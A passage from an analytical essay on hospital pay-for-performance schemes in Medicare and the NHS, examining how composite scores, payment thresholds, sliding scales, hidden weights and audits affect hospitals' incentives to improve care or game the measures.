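| 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 of 12 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | Yes | No | No | 4 of 12 | 0 |
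| 10 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 of 30 | 4 of 10 |

The average score is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, and the all-or-nothing score is 40%.

Smoking advice takes a few minutes, while prompt antibiotics may require another doctor in the emergency department at night. Under the average, giving advice to the five patients who missed it raises the hospital's score to 83%, and so does giving prompt antibiotics to the five who missed those. A hospital that wants to raise its score at the lowest cost will give the advice and may stop there. Weighting antibiotics more heavily would help, but only if the payer knew roughly what each item cost the hospital.

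Under the all-or-nothing rule, giving everyone advice raises the score only from 40% to 50%, because patients 6 to 9 still lack an antibiotic. Giving antibiotics promptly would then raise it from 50% to 100%, compared with 83% to 100% under the average. The hospital therefore has much more reason to take on the difficult item too.

All-or-none scoring has a drawback for patients whose care has already fallen short on one measure. If an antibiotic is late, for example, the hospital earns nothing for giving that patient the other treatments, whereas it would still earn credit for them under an average score.

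The all-or-nothing rule also increases the reward for some false entries. If the hospital backdates the antibiotic for patient 10, its average rises by 3.3 points and its all-or-nothing score by 10. Longer lists make the difference larger. Suppose a hospital meets each of five criteria 80% of the time, with misses occurring at random, and its staff falsely record half of the missed criteria as met. The average rises from 80% to 90%, while the all-or-nothing score rises from about 33% to 59%. Although an all-or-nothing rule discourages hospitals from concentrating on the easy criteria, it needs better protection against false records than an average does.

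### Medicare's Premier demonstration and Value-Based Purchasing

Medicare tried composite scores in the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration, which CMS began in 2003 with Premier, a nationwide organisation of non-profit hospitals. The programme scored hospitals on their care for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, coronary bypass surgery and hip or knee replacement, and paid bonuses to the top fifth in each area. According to RAND's *Analysis of Hospital Pay for Performance*, 123 of the 248 hospitals shared $8.85 million in the first year, an average of about $72,000 each.

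The composite scores rose by 7 to 18 percentage points between the first and third years, but hospitals outside the scheme were improving too. A study by Lindenauer and colleagues, which RAND reviews, covered 613 hospitals and compared those in the demonstration with others that only had to publish their results. Over two years, the hospitals that could earn bonuses improved by 4.3 points more. Adjusting for differences such as starting performance and patient numbers reduced the gap to 2.9 points. Even the adjusted figure may overstate the effect of the bonuses, because Premier's hospitals had volunteered and were already better than average. The hospitals that could earn bonuses also improved more on an all-or-nothing measure, so their gains did not come only from easy items.

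Better scores did not clearly save lives. A longer follow-up found scant evidence that the demonstration reduced deaths within 30 days, Cardiovascular Business reported.

Premier's composite also failed to prevent at least one distortion. It scored hospitals on whether pneumonia patients got an antibiotic within four hours of arrival, often before doctors could be sure of the diagnosis. RAND cites reports that doctors responded by giving antibiotics to a broad range of patients with breathing problems. The data hospitals reported could all have been accurate, since the pneumonia patients did get their drugs on time. Combining many measures does little to prevent overtreatment if they all reward doing more, and Premier's other measures gave hospitals little reason to hold back because the scheme was designed to correct *underuse* of treatment.

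One review found no evidence that care outside the scheme's measures had got worse, which is some evidence that hospitals did not neglect it. RAND judged that there was too little research to tell how much other gaming took place.

Value-Based Purchasing has a more varied composite, with data from claims, the infection surveillance network and surveys, so a hospital would have to manipulate several systems to raise all its scores at once. But the more measures there are, the less money depends on each. If 20 equally weighted measures share the 2% of payments at stake, each controls 0.1%, or $1,000 for every $1 million of base payments. A hospital could reasonably decide that many of them aren't worth working on.

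Evaluations of the programme's early years generally found little or no effect on death rates. Dilution could explain this, but so could a small incentive of any design. The finding isn't evidence that the composite resisted gaming, because hospitals can improve their paperwork without changing how many patients die.

### Advancing Quality in north-west England

In October 2008, the NHS in north-west England introduced Advancing Quality, a close copy of Premier's scheme, and all 24 eligible hospitals joined. The scheme used 28 measures across the same five areas of care. For the first year, it paid hospitals in the top half bonuses of 4% or 2% of their income from the relevant treatments. The bonuses totalled £3.2 million, or about £133,000 per hospital and less than £5,000 per hospital for each measure.

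Despite these small sums, early results looked impressive. In *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England*, Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues (2012) examined 30-day hospital deaths from pneumonia, heart failure and heart attack in the 18 months before and after the scheme began. They compared 134,435 patients in the north-west with 722,139 patients with the same conditions elsewhere in England, and with 241,009 patients in both areas with six conditions outside the scheme. They estimated that the scheme cut the death rate by 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to 890 fewer deaths. Most of the improvement was in pneumonia.

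The two-task model is a reason for caution about the 1.3 points. In McDonald and colleagues' figures, the adjusted death rate for the three conditions fell from 21.9% to 20.1% in the north-west and from 20.2% to 19.3% elsewhere, a difference of 0.9 points. The other 0.4 points come from the six conditions outside the scheme, which did worse in the north-west than elsewhere. Using those patients as a comparison makes sense if the scheme didn't affect them. But if hospitals had moved staff away from them, the calculation would count the harm to them as a benefit of the scheme.

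Kreif, Grieve and colleagues (2015), in *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, reanalysed the same period. They gave more weight to hospitals elsewhere in England whose earlier death rates had followed a similar path to the north-west's, rather than comparing the region with the rest of England as a whole. They no longer found a significant fall in deaths for the three conditions, and deaths for the six others rose significantly, by 0.9 points. One would expect this if hospitals had shifted effort towards patients whose care was rewarded and away from others.

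A longer follow-up, *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014), examined 1,825,518 admissions over a period ending 42 months after the scheme began. Mortality from the three conditions in the scheme continued to fall everywhere, but after the first 18 months it fell 0.7 percentage points more outside the north-west. By the end, the north-west's advantage was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Mortality from conditions outside the scheme fell 1.2 points more in the north-west than elsewhere.

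The early benefit may have faded. After 18 months, the scheme replaced its bonuses with a threat of lost income, which may have made it less effective. Two other regions had also adopted similar incentives, and any improvement there would shrink the north-west's lead. McDonald and colleagues suggest that better habits may have carried over to the treatment of patients outside the scheme. They found limited evidence for this, in that deaths fell most among such patients when their specialists also treated the scheme's three conditions.

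Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) tested for neglect most directly in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*. They linked 3,687,573 emergency patients with 50 conditions outside the scheme to the doctors responsible for them. Patients' death rate rose by 0.32 points relative to the rest of England when neither their doctor nor any of the doctor's colleagues in the same specialty treated any of the three rewarded conditions. These doctors had no rewarded patients to divert their time to, so the hospital probably moved shared resources elsewhere.

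But doctors who treated more patients covered by the scheme had better results with their other patients too. For each additional covered patient a doctor saw per quarter, the death rate among that doctor's other patients fell by 0.008 points, so 40 covered patients a quarter would cancel out the 0.32-point rise. In the two-task model's terms, rewarded and unrewarded care seem to compete for a hospital's resources, while an individual doctor's experience with one helps with the other.

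These estimates have weaknesses. Britteon and colleagues had only one year of data from before the scheme, and the results were no longer significant when they measured doctors' exposure as a share of patients rather than a number of patients. The average rise of 0.22 points for all patients outside the scheme was also not significant. Still, the study shows why adding more measures for pneumonia might not help. The patients at risk of neglect had other illnesses, so a useful extra measure would have to include those patients, as the death rate for all emergency patients does.

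None of these mortality studies measured gaming directly. Deaths are hard to hide, but hospitals could lower an adjusted death rate by recording more illnesses. This probably doesn't explain the early result, because recorded patient characteristics changed in similar ways inside and outside the north-west. The treatment scores, on which the bonuses depended, are harder to trust. Sixty-eight days after the end of each month, staff received a list of the patients who counted towards the score, and they then had 30 days to enter the care those patients had received. They therefore knew which entries affected the score, much like coders labelling infections after discharge.

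McDonald and colleagues caution that the scores reflect what staff recorded, not necessarily the care they gave. Scores rose throughout the scheme, and some were associated with lower death rates, but the treatments alone could not explain associations that strong. The scheme also paid for training, data feedback and specialist nurses, which may have improved care in ways the measures missed. Running the scheme for the first 18 months cost just over £7 million, compared with £5 million in bonuses.

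Advancing Quality first paid hospitals according to their average score and later switched to the all-or-nothing score. The mortality studies don't separate the effect of this switch from everything else that changed.

### The hip-fracture tariff

England's best practice tariff for hip fractures is a purer example of an all-or-nothing rule, because all seven of its criteria are compulsory. *The Introduction of a Multidisciplinary Hip Fracture Pathway to Optimise Patient Care* explains that, since the tariff began in 2010, hospitals have also had to submit data to the National Hip Fracture Database, an existing clinical registry, to earn the extra payment.

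The registry makes the tariff more trustworthy than a scheme that relies on billing codes. Hospitals can use it to compare their care with other hospitals', which gives them a reason besides payment to want accurate data. Several criteria also depend on timing, such as surgery within 36 hours, and an inspector could check those times against operating-theatre logs. But the hospital supplies the registry data, so checking a claim against the registry mostly tests whether two of the hospital's own records agree.

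Hospitals do report failures that cost them money. *Achieving hip fracture surgery within 36 hours* reports that only 71.4% of patients in the registry had surgery within the time limit, which lost hospitals £15.9 million in payments. Missing one criterion forfeits the extra payment, so hospitals could have earned it for at most 71.4% of patients. If hospitals had been falsifying surgery times freely, they would be unlikely to have reported so many failures. This is weak evidence, however, because it can't rule out false entries for patients who were only an hour or two late.

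Deaths within 30 days of a hip fracture fell from 8.3% in 2009 to 6.1% in 2018. *Mortality Following Distal Femur Fractures Versus Proximal Femur Fractures in Elderly Population* credits the combination of prompt surgery and care from several specialties, which the tariff rewards. But it is unclear how much the payment contributed, because the trend has no comparison group and the registry and new national guidelines encouraged the same changes. The death rate also doesn't measure gaming. A better test of gaming would compare surgery times in the registry with theatre logs, particularly for operations recorded just before the 36-hour limit.

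All this checking takes work. McDonald and colleagues summarise an earlier evaluation of best practice tariffs, which found that hospitals did less well on criteria that required a lot of extra data collection. Some of those low scores may be due to hospitals not recording care they had provided.

### Choosing the weights

Critics of composites object that the weights are arbitrary and can determine who gets paid. For example, suppose one hospital has 90 points for treatment and 50 from patient surveys, and another has 60 and 75. If treatment counts for 70% of the total, the first hospital scores higher, by 78 to 64.5. If it counts for 30%, the second scores higher, by 70.5 to 62. RAND notes that the weights given to different areas of performance affect how money moves between hospitals.

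Critics also say that a single number hides failures. The first hospital's total of 78 looks respectable even though its patients are unhappy. All-or-nothing scores hide how much care was missed, because a patient who missed only smoking advice counts the same as one who missed every part of their care.

The reply to the first complaint is that a payer with several measures can't avoid weighting them. If it pays for each measure separately, the amounts it pays act as weights, and equal weights are also a choice. The payer can at least give reasons for its weights, such as the expected benefit to patients or the cost of providing the treatment. McDonald and colleagues point out that this takes extra analysis and makes the score harder for doctors and patients to understand. Weighting by importance alone is also risky. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that a payer should sometimes give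 only a small reward for an important, well-measured task if that task competes with something the payer can't measure.

Failures hidden by the total are easier to deal with. A payer can publish every component next to the total, and can set a minimum for each so that good results on one measure don't make up for dangerous results on another. A minimum keeps some of the discipline of an all-or-nothing rule while still rewarding partial improvement above it. But it makes a false entry most valuable to a hospital just below the minimum, so the records of those hospitals most need checking.

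## Setting the payment rule: thresholds, rankings and sliding scales

A minimum score is one kind of threshold, a point at which a hospital's payment jumps. Two payers can use the same measure, recorded by the same staff, and still give hospitals very different incentives to manipulate it. Suppose one payer fines hospitals £1,000 for every late patient, while another fines them nothing for up to 100 late patients and a flat £100,000 for more than 100. Under the first rule, changing one late patient's record saves any hospital £1,000. Under the second, the same change saves £100,000 for a hospital with 101 late patients and nothing for a hospital with 60 or 160.

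### How manipulation shows up near a line

When enough cases move across a threshold to the passing side, they pile up just inside it, which analysts call bunching. For example, English ambulance services in the early 2000s were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The number of responses should decline gradually as response times get longer, but at some services it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites an inspectorate's finding that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

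To estimate how many cases moved across the limit, analysts fit a smooth curve to the data well away from the limit and extend it through the range close to the limit. Suppose the curve predicts 400 responses in the last half-minute before the limit and 380 in the half-minute after it, but the records contain 600 and 180. About 200 responses have moved from after the limit to before it. The excess before the limit should roughly match the shortfall after it.

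You can't tell from bunching at a threshold whether ambulance crews drove faster or somebody altered the log. Bunching can also have an innocent cause, so it is worth checking whether it moves when the payer moves the threshold.

### Long-term care hospitals

In Medicare's long-term care hospitals, a payment threshold changed how long patients stayed. These hospitals treat patients who need weeks of care, such as those on ventilators, and their average stay must exceed 25 days. In October 2002, Medicare began replacing daily payments with a fixed price per stay. Officials worried that hospitals would send patients home after a few days and still collect the full price, so they kept paying by the day for short stays. The cutoff is five-sixths of the typical stay for the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), or about 23 days on average.

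Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they create a jump in payment when a patient's stay reaches a threshold. *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) reports that the payment rises by an average of $1,380 a day before the threshold, jumps by $13,625 when the patient reaches it, and then stops rising. The day of the jump, which people in the industry call the "magic day", therefore brings in about as much as ten earlier days, and every day after that only adds costs.

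Einav and colleagues found that the share of stays ending on a given day rose from about 2% to 9% at the payment threshold. Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2017) found in *Strategic Patient Discharge* that hospitals discharged 25.7% of patients in the three days after the threshold and 6.8% in the three days before it.

Recovery times alone don't seem to explain the spike in discharges at the payment threshold, even though Medicare bases the threshold on typical stays. Eliason and colleagues found no spike in 2002, before the new payment system. For patients on ventilators, the threshold moved from day 30 in 2004 to day 27 in 2013, and the spike moved with it. Hospitals sent 6.1 times as many of these patients home on the threshold day as on the day before, while deaths, whose timing hospitals can't choose, showed no spike.

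Hospitals also differed in how strongly they responded. For-profit hospitals discharged 9.2 times as many ventilator patients on the magic day as on the day before, and non-profit hospitals 4.6 times as many. When one of the two largest chains bought a hospital, this ratio rose on average from 8.7 to 15.1. At one chain hospital in Kansas, a Medicare inspector found that a case manager had refused to discharge a patient even though the patient's doctor and family wanted the discharge. The hospital had calculated that it would lose $3,853.52 by discharging the patient then.

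The spike understates the delay, because hospitals start holding on to patients well before the threshold. Only about 2% of patients a day leave for reasons the hospital can't control, so a patient who is five days away has about a 90% chance of reaching it. At that point, the jump in payment is already worth about $12,300 to the hospital on average. Eliason and colleagues modelled these daily decisions and estimated that patients would leave about a week earlier if the threshold gave hospitals no reason to keep them.

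An unnecessary week in hospital is unpleasant, but it is less clear whether the delays harmed patients' health. About 30% of patients die within 90 days of admission, so a large effect on deaths should be visible. Einav and colleagues found no change in the death rate around the threshold, even when they followed patients after discharge. They also used small year-to-year shifts in the threshold to rule out an increase of more than 1.8% in 90-day deaths for each extra day in hospital. An early working paper by Eliason and colleagues reported worse outcomes, but their later version describes the effect on infections, medical errors and deaths during the stay as an open question.

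Removing the jump in payment would end the bunching of discharges, but hospitals might still keep patients too long. In 2014 MedPAC proposed replacing the jump with higher daily payments before the threshold. Eliason and colleagues estimated that this would shorten stays by only about a day, because each day before the threshold would pay better. Paying hospitals their costs plus 5% would also end the bunching, but stays would get longer because every day would earn a profit. Einav and colleagues found payment schedules without a jump that would save Medicare up to about $2,100 per admission and leave the hospitals no worse off.

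Medicare might save more by not using these hospitals at all. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2023), in *Long-Term Care Hospitals*, found that most of the hospitals' patients would otherwise have gone to skilled nursing facilities, which provide similar care for much less. Patients did no better in the long-term care hospitals on any outcome the researchers could measure, and Medicare could save about $4.6 billion a year by not sending them there.

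### England's four-hour target

The four-hour target in English emergency departments has two thresholds. Each patient has a limit of 240 minutes, and each hospital must meet that limit for a set share of patients, which was 98% from December 2004 and 95% from November 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that a hospital that missed the 95% level in any week of 2011/12 paid a fine of about $300 for every late patient. The average payment for treating a patient was $140.

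Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients in a week. It owes nothing if 950 of them leave within four hours, but $15,300 (51 × $300) if only 949 do. Getting one more patient out in time is therefore worth $15,300 to a hospital at 949, but only $300 to a hospital at 940. The fines probably mattered less, though, than the risk that managers who kept missing the target would lose their jobs. Hospital staff told the researchers that they tried to get as many patients as possible out within four hours, whatever percentage the official target required.

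The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department appeared to fall quickly, from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. But Bevan and Hood point out that in 2004/05 the official share seen within four hours was 96%, while only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. That 19-point gap is large, even if some patients misjudged how long they waited.

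Bevan and Hood also document several ways hospitals improved their figures. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the NHS was measuring performance. Some left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

Doctors also admitted patients to wards as the deadline approached, which stopped the clock. Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. Because the whole country had adopted the target at once and nobody had good data from before, they used a bunching method, fitting a curve to waits of less than 180 minutes and more than 400 to estimate what waits in between would have been without the target. Waits in that range were 21 minutes shorter than the curve predicted.

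They then applied the method to admissions, which spiked just before four hours. Part of the spike came from patients who would have waited longer without the target and were more likely to need admission anyway. After allowing for this, the target raised the admission rate in the hour before the deadline by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions did not detectably increase procedures or days in hospital, so many of them seem to have been placeholders. They still added $126 per patient to government spending on inpatient care.

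Despite this gaming, the four-hour target seems to have saved lives. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by about 0.4 percentage points (14%), and deaths within a year fell by about 0.3 points (3%). The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that this amounted to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

Deaths probably fell because patients were diagnosed and treated sooner. Gruber and colleagues found that patients with the most severe diagnoses had the largest reductions in both waits and deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, yet deaths fell by about as much. If the extra admissions had been saving lives, deaths should have fallen by less.

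The shorter waits also seem to have been mostly real. If waiting times are recorded honestly in minutes, each last digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. Using this test, Gruber and colleagues judged that less than 1% of records were miscoded. Hospitals could have evaded the test by varying the last digit, but 23% of them missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, which would be odd if they could change the times freely. These data are several years later than Bevan and Hood's, so they don't rule out more false recording in the early years.

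The mortality estimate's two main assumptions are that the target didn't slow the care of patients who left within three hours, and that the patients whom doctors hurried were similar to those who still missed the deadline. The hurried patients had slightly more previous illness, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Both assumptions held up reasonably well in several tests. But the exact size of the effect depends on a curve drawn through a gap of more than three hours, so I am less confident in the 14% than in the direction of the effect.

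Bevan and Hood's account of gaming is compatible with the fall in deaths. Hospitals distorted the figures, but the deadline also led them to do something that mattered for survival. Other waiting-time targets clearly caused harm. One hospital met its target for first eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

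### One infection under two payment rules

Medicare cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals that do worst on hospital-acquired conditions, while its Value-Based Purchasing program uses a sliding scale. The two designs can be compared using hypothetical hospitals that each receive $50 million a year from Medicare and differ only in their number of infections. Under the quartile rule, a hospital with 20 or more infections falls in the worst quarter and loses $500,000. Under the sliding scale, a hospital loses $12,500 per infection, up to $500,000 at 40 infections. The table shows what a hospital gains by relabelling one infection as present on admission.

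| Infections before relabelling | Gain under the quartile rule | Gain under the sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | $12,500 |
| 20 | $500,000 | $12,500 |
| 30 | $0 | $12,500 |

Which rule leads to more gaming depends on how much it costs a hospital to relabel an infection, including the risk of getting caught. If relabelling costs $20,000, it is never profitable under the sliding scale, but it is very profitable for a hospital at the cutoff. If it costs $5,000, it is profitable for every hospital on the sliding scale. A sliding scale therefore needs checks that make each false label cost more than $12,500, which is much easier to achieve than the $500,000 needed to deter a hospital at the cutoff.

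The quartile rule doesn't protect against larger manipulations either. A hospital with 30 infections gains nothing by relabelling one, but relabelling 11 would save it $500,000, or about $45,000 per infection relabelled.

In practice, hospitals don't know exactly where a ranking's cutoff will fall, because it depends on other hospitals' results. If a hospital with 20 infections thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be any number from 16 to 25, relabelling one infection has a 10% chance of saving $500,000, so it is worth $50,000 on average. That is less than the hospital could gain by relabelling at a known cutoff, but still four times the gain under the sliding scale. The uncertainty also makes gaming harder to detect, since hospitals have no fixed number to bunch around.

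Cliffs also magnify the effect of luck. Suppose infections occur at random and the cutoff stays at 20. A hospital that averages 18 infections a year will have 20 or more in about 35% of years and lose $500,000 each time. A worse hospital that averages 22 will avoid the penalty in about 31% of years. On the sliding scale, two extra infections caused by bad luck cost a hospital $25,000. Using several years of data reduces these errors, but hospitals then wait longer to be rewarded for improving.

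A sliding scale rewards small improvements only where payment changes with performance. The HRRP penalty has no jump, but hospitals whose readmission ratio is well below 1, or whose calculated penalty is far above the cap, have little to gain from a small improvement. Bevan and Hood warn that a target can even encourage hospitals that are beating it to let their performance decline.

Raising the target each year to match past performance creates a different problem, called the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back because a good year makes the next one harder. Value-Based Purchasing's points for improvement may create a mild version of this effect, though hospitals that already score well can rely on points for achievement instead.

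### Keeping the rule uncertain

If hospitals game a rule because they know exactly how it works, a payer could tell them less. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the procedure in advance and the details afterwards, just as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. The emergency departments that brought in extra staff for the measured period could not have timed this if the NHS had picked the weeks at random afterwards.

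A payer can also keep hospitals uncertain about the weights. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analysed this in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, using a version of the two-task model in which the payer doesn't know which task is easier. Suppose a hospital has 10 hours to divide between preventing infections and teaching patients, and finds teaching slightly easier. If the payer offers £60 an hour for either task, the hospital spends all 10 hours teaching and earns £600.

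Now the payer announces that a coin toss, held after the work is done, will decide which task pays £100 an hour and which pays £20. Ten hours of teaching will earn either £1,000 or £200, which is still £600 on average. Five hours on each task will earn £600 for certain, so a hospital that dislikes risk has a reason to split its time.

Hiding the weights helps only if the hospital dislikes risk enough and the payer needs both tasks done. If the payer already knows which task is easier, it can do better with a published formula. Even when uncertainty spreads effort across both tasks, hospitals bear more risk, and the payer may have to pay them more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues found that hiding the weights works best when the agent, here the hospital, only slightly prefers one task.

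The coin toss could also be unfair. A large company with ample reserves might ignore the risk and keep concentrating on the easier task, while an unlucky result could force a small rural hospital to cut staff. Hospitals may also learn less from the scheme, because they have less reason to train people or buy equipment for a measure that might count for very little. Publishing the weights afterwards would let hospitals check their payments but would come too late to guide that year's work.

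The argument for hiding the weights in hospital payment is based on theory and on analogies such as unseen exams. Bevan and Hood give no example of a hospital scheme that tried it, and Medicare publishes its measures and formulas in advance.

Uncertainty is probably more useful for weights and measurement dates than for payment thresholds, because a sliding scale can create the same average incentive as a random threshold without making anybody's income depend on chance. Suppose Medicare chose the magic day, when the payment jumps by $13,625, at random from a ten-day range. Each extra day in the range would have a 10% chance of triggering the jump, so it would be worth about $1,360 on average. Medicare could instead pay an extra $1,360 for each of those days.

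## Auditing the records

A sliding scale lowers what a hospital can gain from a false entry, but somebody still has to look for false entries. An audit checks a sample of records against better evidence than the score uses, usually the patient's notes for a hospital claim. Medicare and the NHS both began auditing hospitals nationwide in the late 2000s. Medicare mainly wanted to recover money it should not have paid, while the NHS wanted to know whether hospitals' codes were accurate enough to base payments on.

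### How auditors choose and score records

Medicare's recovery audit contractors are firms that each cover one region of the country. Each firm runs an algorithm over claims that Medicare has already paid, looking for missing documents, wrong codes or, since 2011, hospital stays the patient may not have needed. A nurse or coder then asks the hospital for the notes on the flagged claims and decides whether Medicare paid the right amount. According to Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2023), 57% of these manual reviews in 2011 found nothing wrong, 37% found an overpayment and 6% an underpayment. The hospital repaid any overpayment, usually without a fine, and the firm earned 9% to 12.5% of the amount repaid. At the programme's peak, auditors checked about 4% of all hospital admissions.

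In England, the Audit Commission, a public watchdog, audited Payment by Results. *Findings of the national PbR data Assurance Framework* (Peskett, Davis and Saunders, 2008) describes the method. The Commission first compared hospital trusts on 23 indicators to find areas where a trust's data looked unusual. Auditors then took 300 episodes of care at each trust, split across four areas, and recoded them from the clinical records. If the new codes put a patient in a different HRG, the trust had probably charged the wrong price.

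The auditors reported both the gross error, which adds overcharges and undercharges together, and the net error, which subtracts undercharges from overcharges. Only the net error shows whether the mistakes favoured the hospital. Suppose the auditors check 100 stays priced at £2,000 each and find that the trust overcharged for five by £500 each and undercharged for another five by the same amount. The gross error is £5,000, or 2.5% of the total, but the net error is zero. If the trust had overcharged for all ten, both errors would be £5,000.

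### Random and targeted samples

Suppose a hospital submits 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong, and an algorithm flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong. Auditors who check 100 claims at random will find about 5 errors, while auditors who check 100 flagged claims will find about 30. Targeting is the better way to recover money. But auditors can't infer the hospital's overall error rate, which is 5%, from the 30% rate among flagged claims. The 30% rate would change if the algorithm improved, even if the hospital's coding stayed the same. A targeted audit would also miss the 200 errors among the unflagged claims, and a hospital that worked out what triggers a flag could move its errors there.

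Medicare uses both targeted and random samples. Its recovery auditors target claims, while a separate programme checks random ones to estimate how much Medicare pays improperly, which includes payments with inadequate paperwork as well as fraud. The estimate for fiscal year 2024 was 7.66% of traditional Medicare payments, according to CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025). For 2016 it was over $41 billion, of which the recovery auditors collected less than 1%, according to CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016*. CMS could not have estimated that share without the random sample.

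Auditors need a fairly large random sample to learn much about one hospital. If they check 100 claims and find 5 errors, the margin of error is about four percentage points. With 300 episodes and an error rate near 9%, it is about three points, which is precise enough to identify a very bad trust but not to rank the ordinary ones.

Auditors can also target hospitals instead of claims. In *Hospital short-stay policy issues* (2015), MedPAC criticized Medicare for limiting how many claims an auditor could check at each hospital, which led auditors to spread their work across nearly all of them. Hospitals with many doubtful stays got too little scrutiny, and the others had to find and copy records for little purpose. MedPAC wanted auditors to concentrate on the hospitals with the highest rates of short stays. A newer programme, Targeted Probe and Educate, works more like this. Medicare's claims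 processors pick providers with high denial rates or unusual billing, check 20 to 40 claims from each, explain the errors, and repeat up to twice if necessary.

### Neighbouring hospitals with different auditors

Auditors go where they expect to find errors, so comparing heavily audited hospitals with lightly audited ones would confuse the effect of auditing with the reasons for it. Shi avoided this problem by comparing hospitals on either side of the borders between the auditors' four regions. In 2011, the firms in the Northeast and West audited a little over 3% of the average hospital's admissions, while those in the Midwest and South audited less than 2%. One Oklahoma hospital had an audit rate of 1.4%, while its neighbours across the border in Kansas averaged 5.4%.

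Shi compared 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border with their neighbours on the other side, from 2007 to 2015. A hospital's audit rate might reflect its own mistakes, so she predicted it from the rate at other hospitals in the same state, which depends mostly on how zealous the region's auditor is. Before 2011, hospitals on the two sides followed similar trends.

For each extra percentage point of admissions that the auditor checked in 2011, a hospital had 1.1% fewer admissions that year and 1.9% fewer in 2012. One point is a large change, since the average audit rate was 2.2%. Most of the reduction was in stays of two days or less, which fell by 4.6% by 2012. Medicare was most suspicious of these stays because the fixed DRG price makes them profitable. MedPAC calculated that payments for one-day stays in 2012 exceeded their cost by 55%.

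The table shows what one extra point of auditing was worth to Medicare at a typical hospital by the end of 2015. The two columns differ because Medicare offered in 2014 to return 68% of disputed payments to hospitals that dropped their appeals. The first column shows the value if Medicare returned 68% of everything the auditors had reclaimed, and the second shows the value if it returned nothing.

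| | 68% returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Payments avoided through fewer admissions | about $1.85 million | about $1.85 million |
| Total saved | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Auditors' fees | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Saved per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

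Reclaimed payments alone would have returned about $2.60 per dollar spent in the first case. CMS's figure for 2016, which leaves out deterrence, was $4.57. A payer that judges its auditors by the money they bring in will therefore badly underestimate their value, and may audit too little.

The $24 to $29 figure is probably somewhat too high for what the whole programme achieved per dollar. The costs include the auditors' fees but not what the government spent on administration and appeals. The savings are reductions in inpatient payments, but if hospitals put many of the same patients under observation instead, Medicare still had to pay for that. MedPAC found that for six common conditions, observation cost Medicare a third to a half as much as a one-day admission. Part of Medicare's saving is also just a loss for hospitals, because a patient on the same ward uses much the same staff and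 equipment however the stay is billed.

The fall in admissions was statistically significant in each year from 2011 to 2013, but the average fall of 1.5% over 2011 to 2015 was not.

Compliance costs were mostly a one-off. Hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5% in 2011 for each extra point of auditing, then returned to about their previous level, although audits continued. Shi attributes the rise to training, consultants and software that checks whether an admission meets Medicare's rules while the patient is still in the emergency department. In 2012, hospitals were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be installing or upgrading such software for each extra point of auditing. The cost of answering auditors' letters should have lasted as long as the audits did, so it was probably not the main cost.

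### Arriving before or after midnight

Fewer admissions are an improvement only if the patients who were not admitted didn't need to be. Shi tested this using the two-midnight rule of 2013. Under the rule, auditors generally don't challenge an admission if the patient's time in hospital, counted from arrival in the emergency department, crosses two midnights, but they can still challenge shorter stays.

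A patient who arrives at 11:30 on Monday night crosses a second midnight after 24½ hours, while one who arrives an hour later does so after 47½ hours. The two may be equally ill, but the hospital is more likely to be audited for admitting the second.

Shi examined about 1.25 million emergency visits by Medicare patients in Florida who arrived between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. She compared patients who arrived before midnight with those who arrived after it, and measured how the difference between them changed once the rule took effect. The rule made hospitals 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the after-midnight patients, from a base of 42%, and 0.7 points more likely to put them under observation. The share they sent home did not change. The share of patients who returned to any Florida hospital within 30 days rose by 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero.

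That average is a weak test of harm, because the rule affected only about 7 patients in 1,000. Its margin of error includes an increase of about half a percentage point, or 5 extra return visits per 1,000 patients, which would be serious if the patients returning were the ones the rule affected. Shi's results by severity are more convincing. Hospitals still admitted the sickest patients and not the mildest cases, but the chance of admission for patients in the middle fell by up to 5 percentage points, or a quarter. Those patients did not return significantly more often either.

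The Florida data don't include deaths after discharge. A rougher analysis of national claims found no increase in deaths within 30 days, though Shi treats this result as only suggestive because Medicare claims identify emergency visits unreliably. The test also provides little evidence about the risk of sending such patients home, since most of those affected stayed in hospital under observation.

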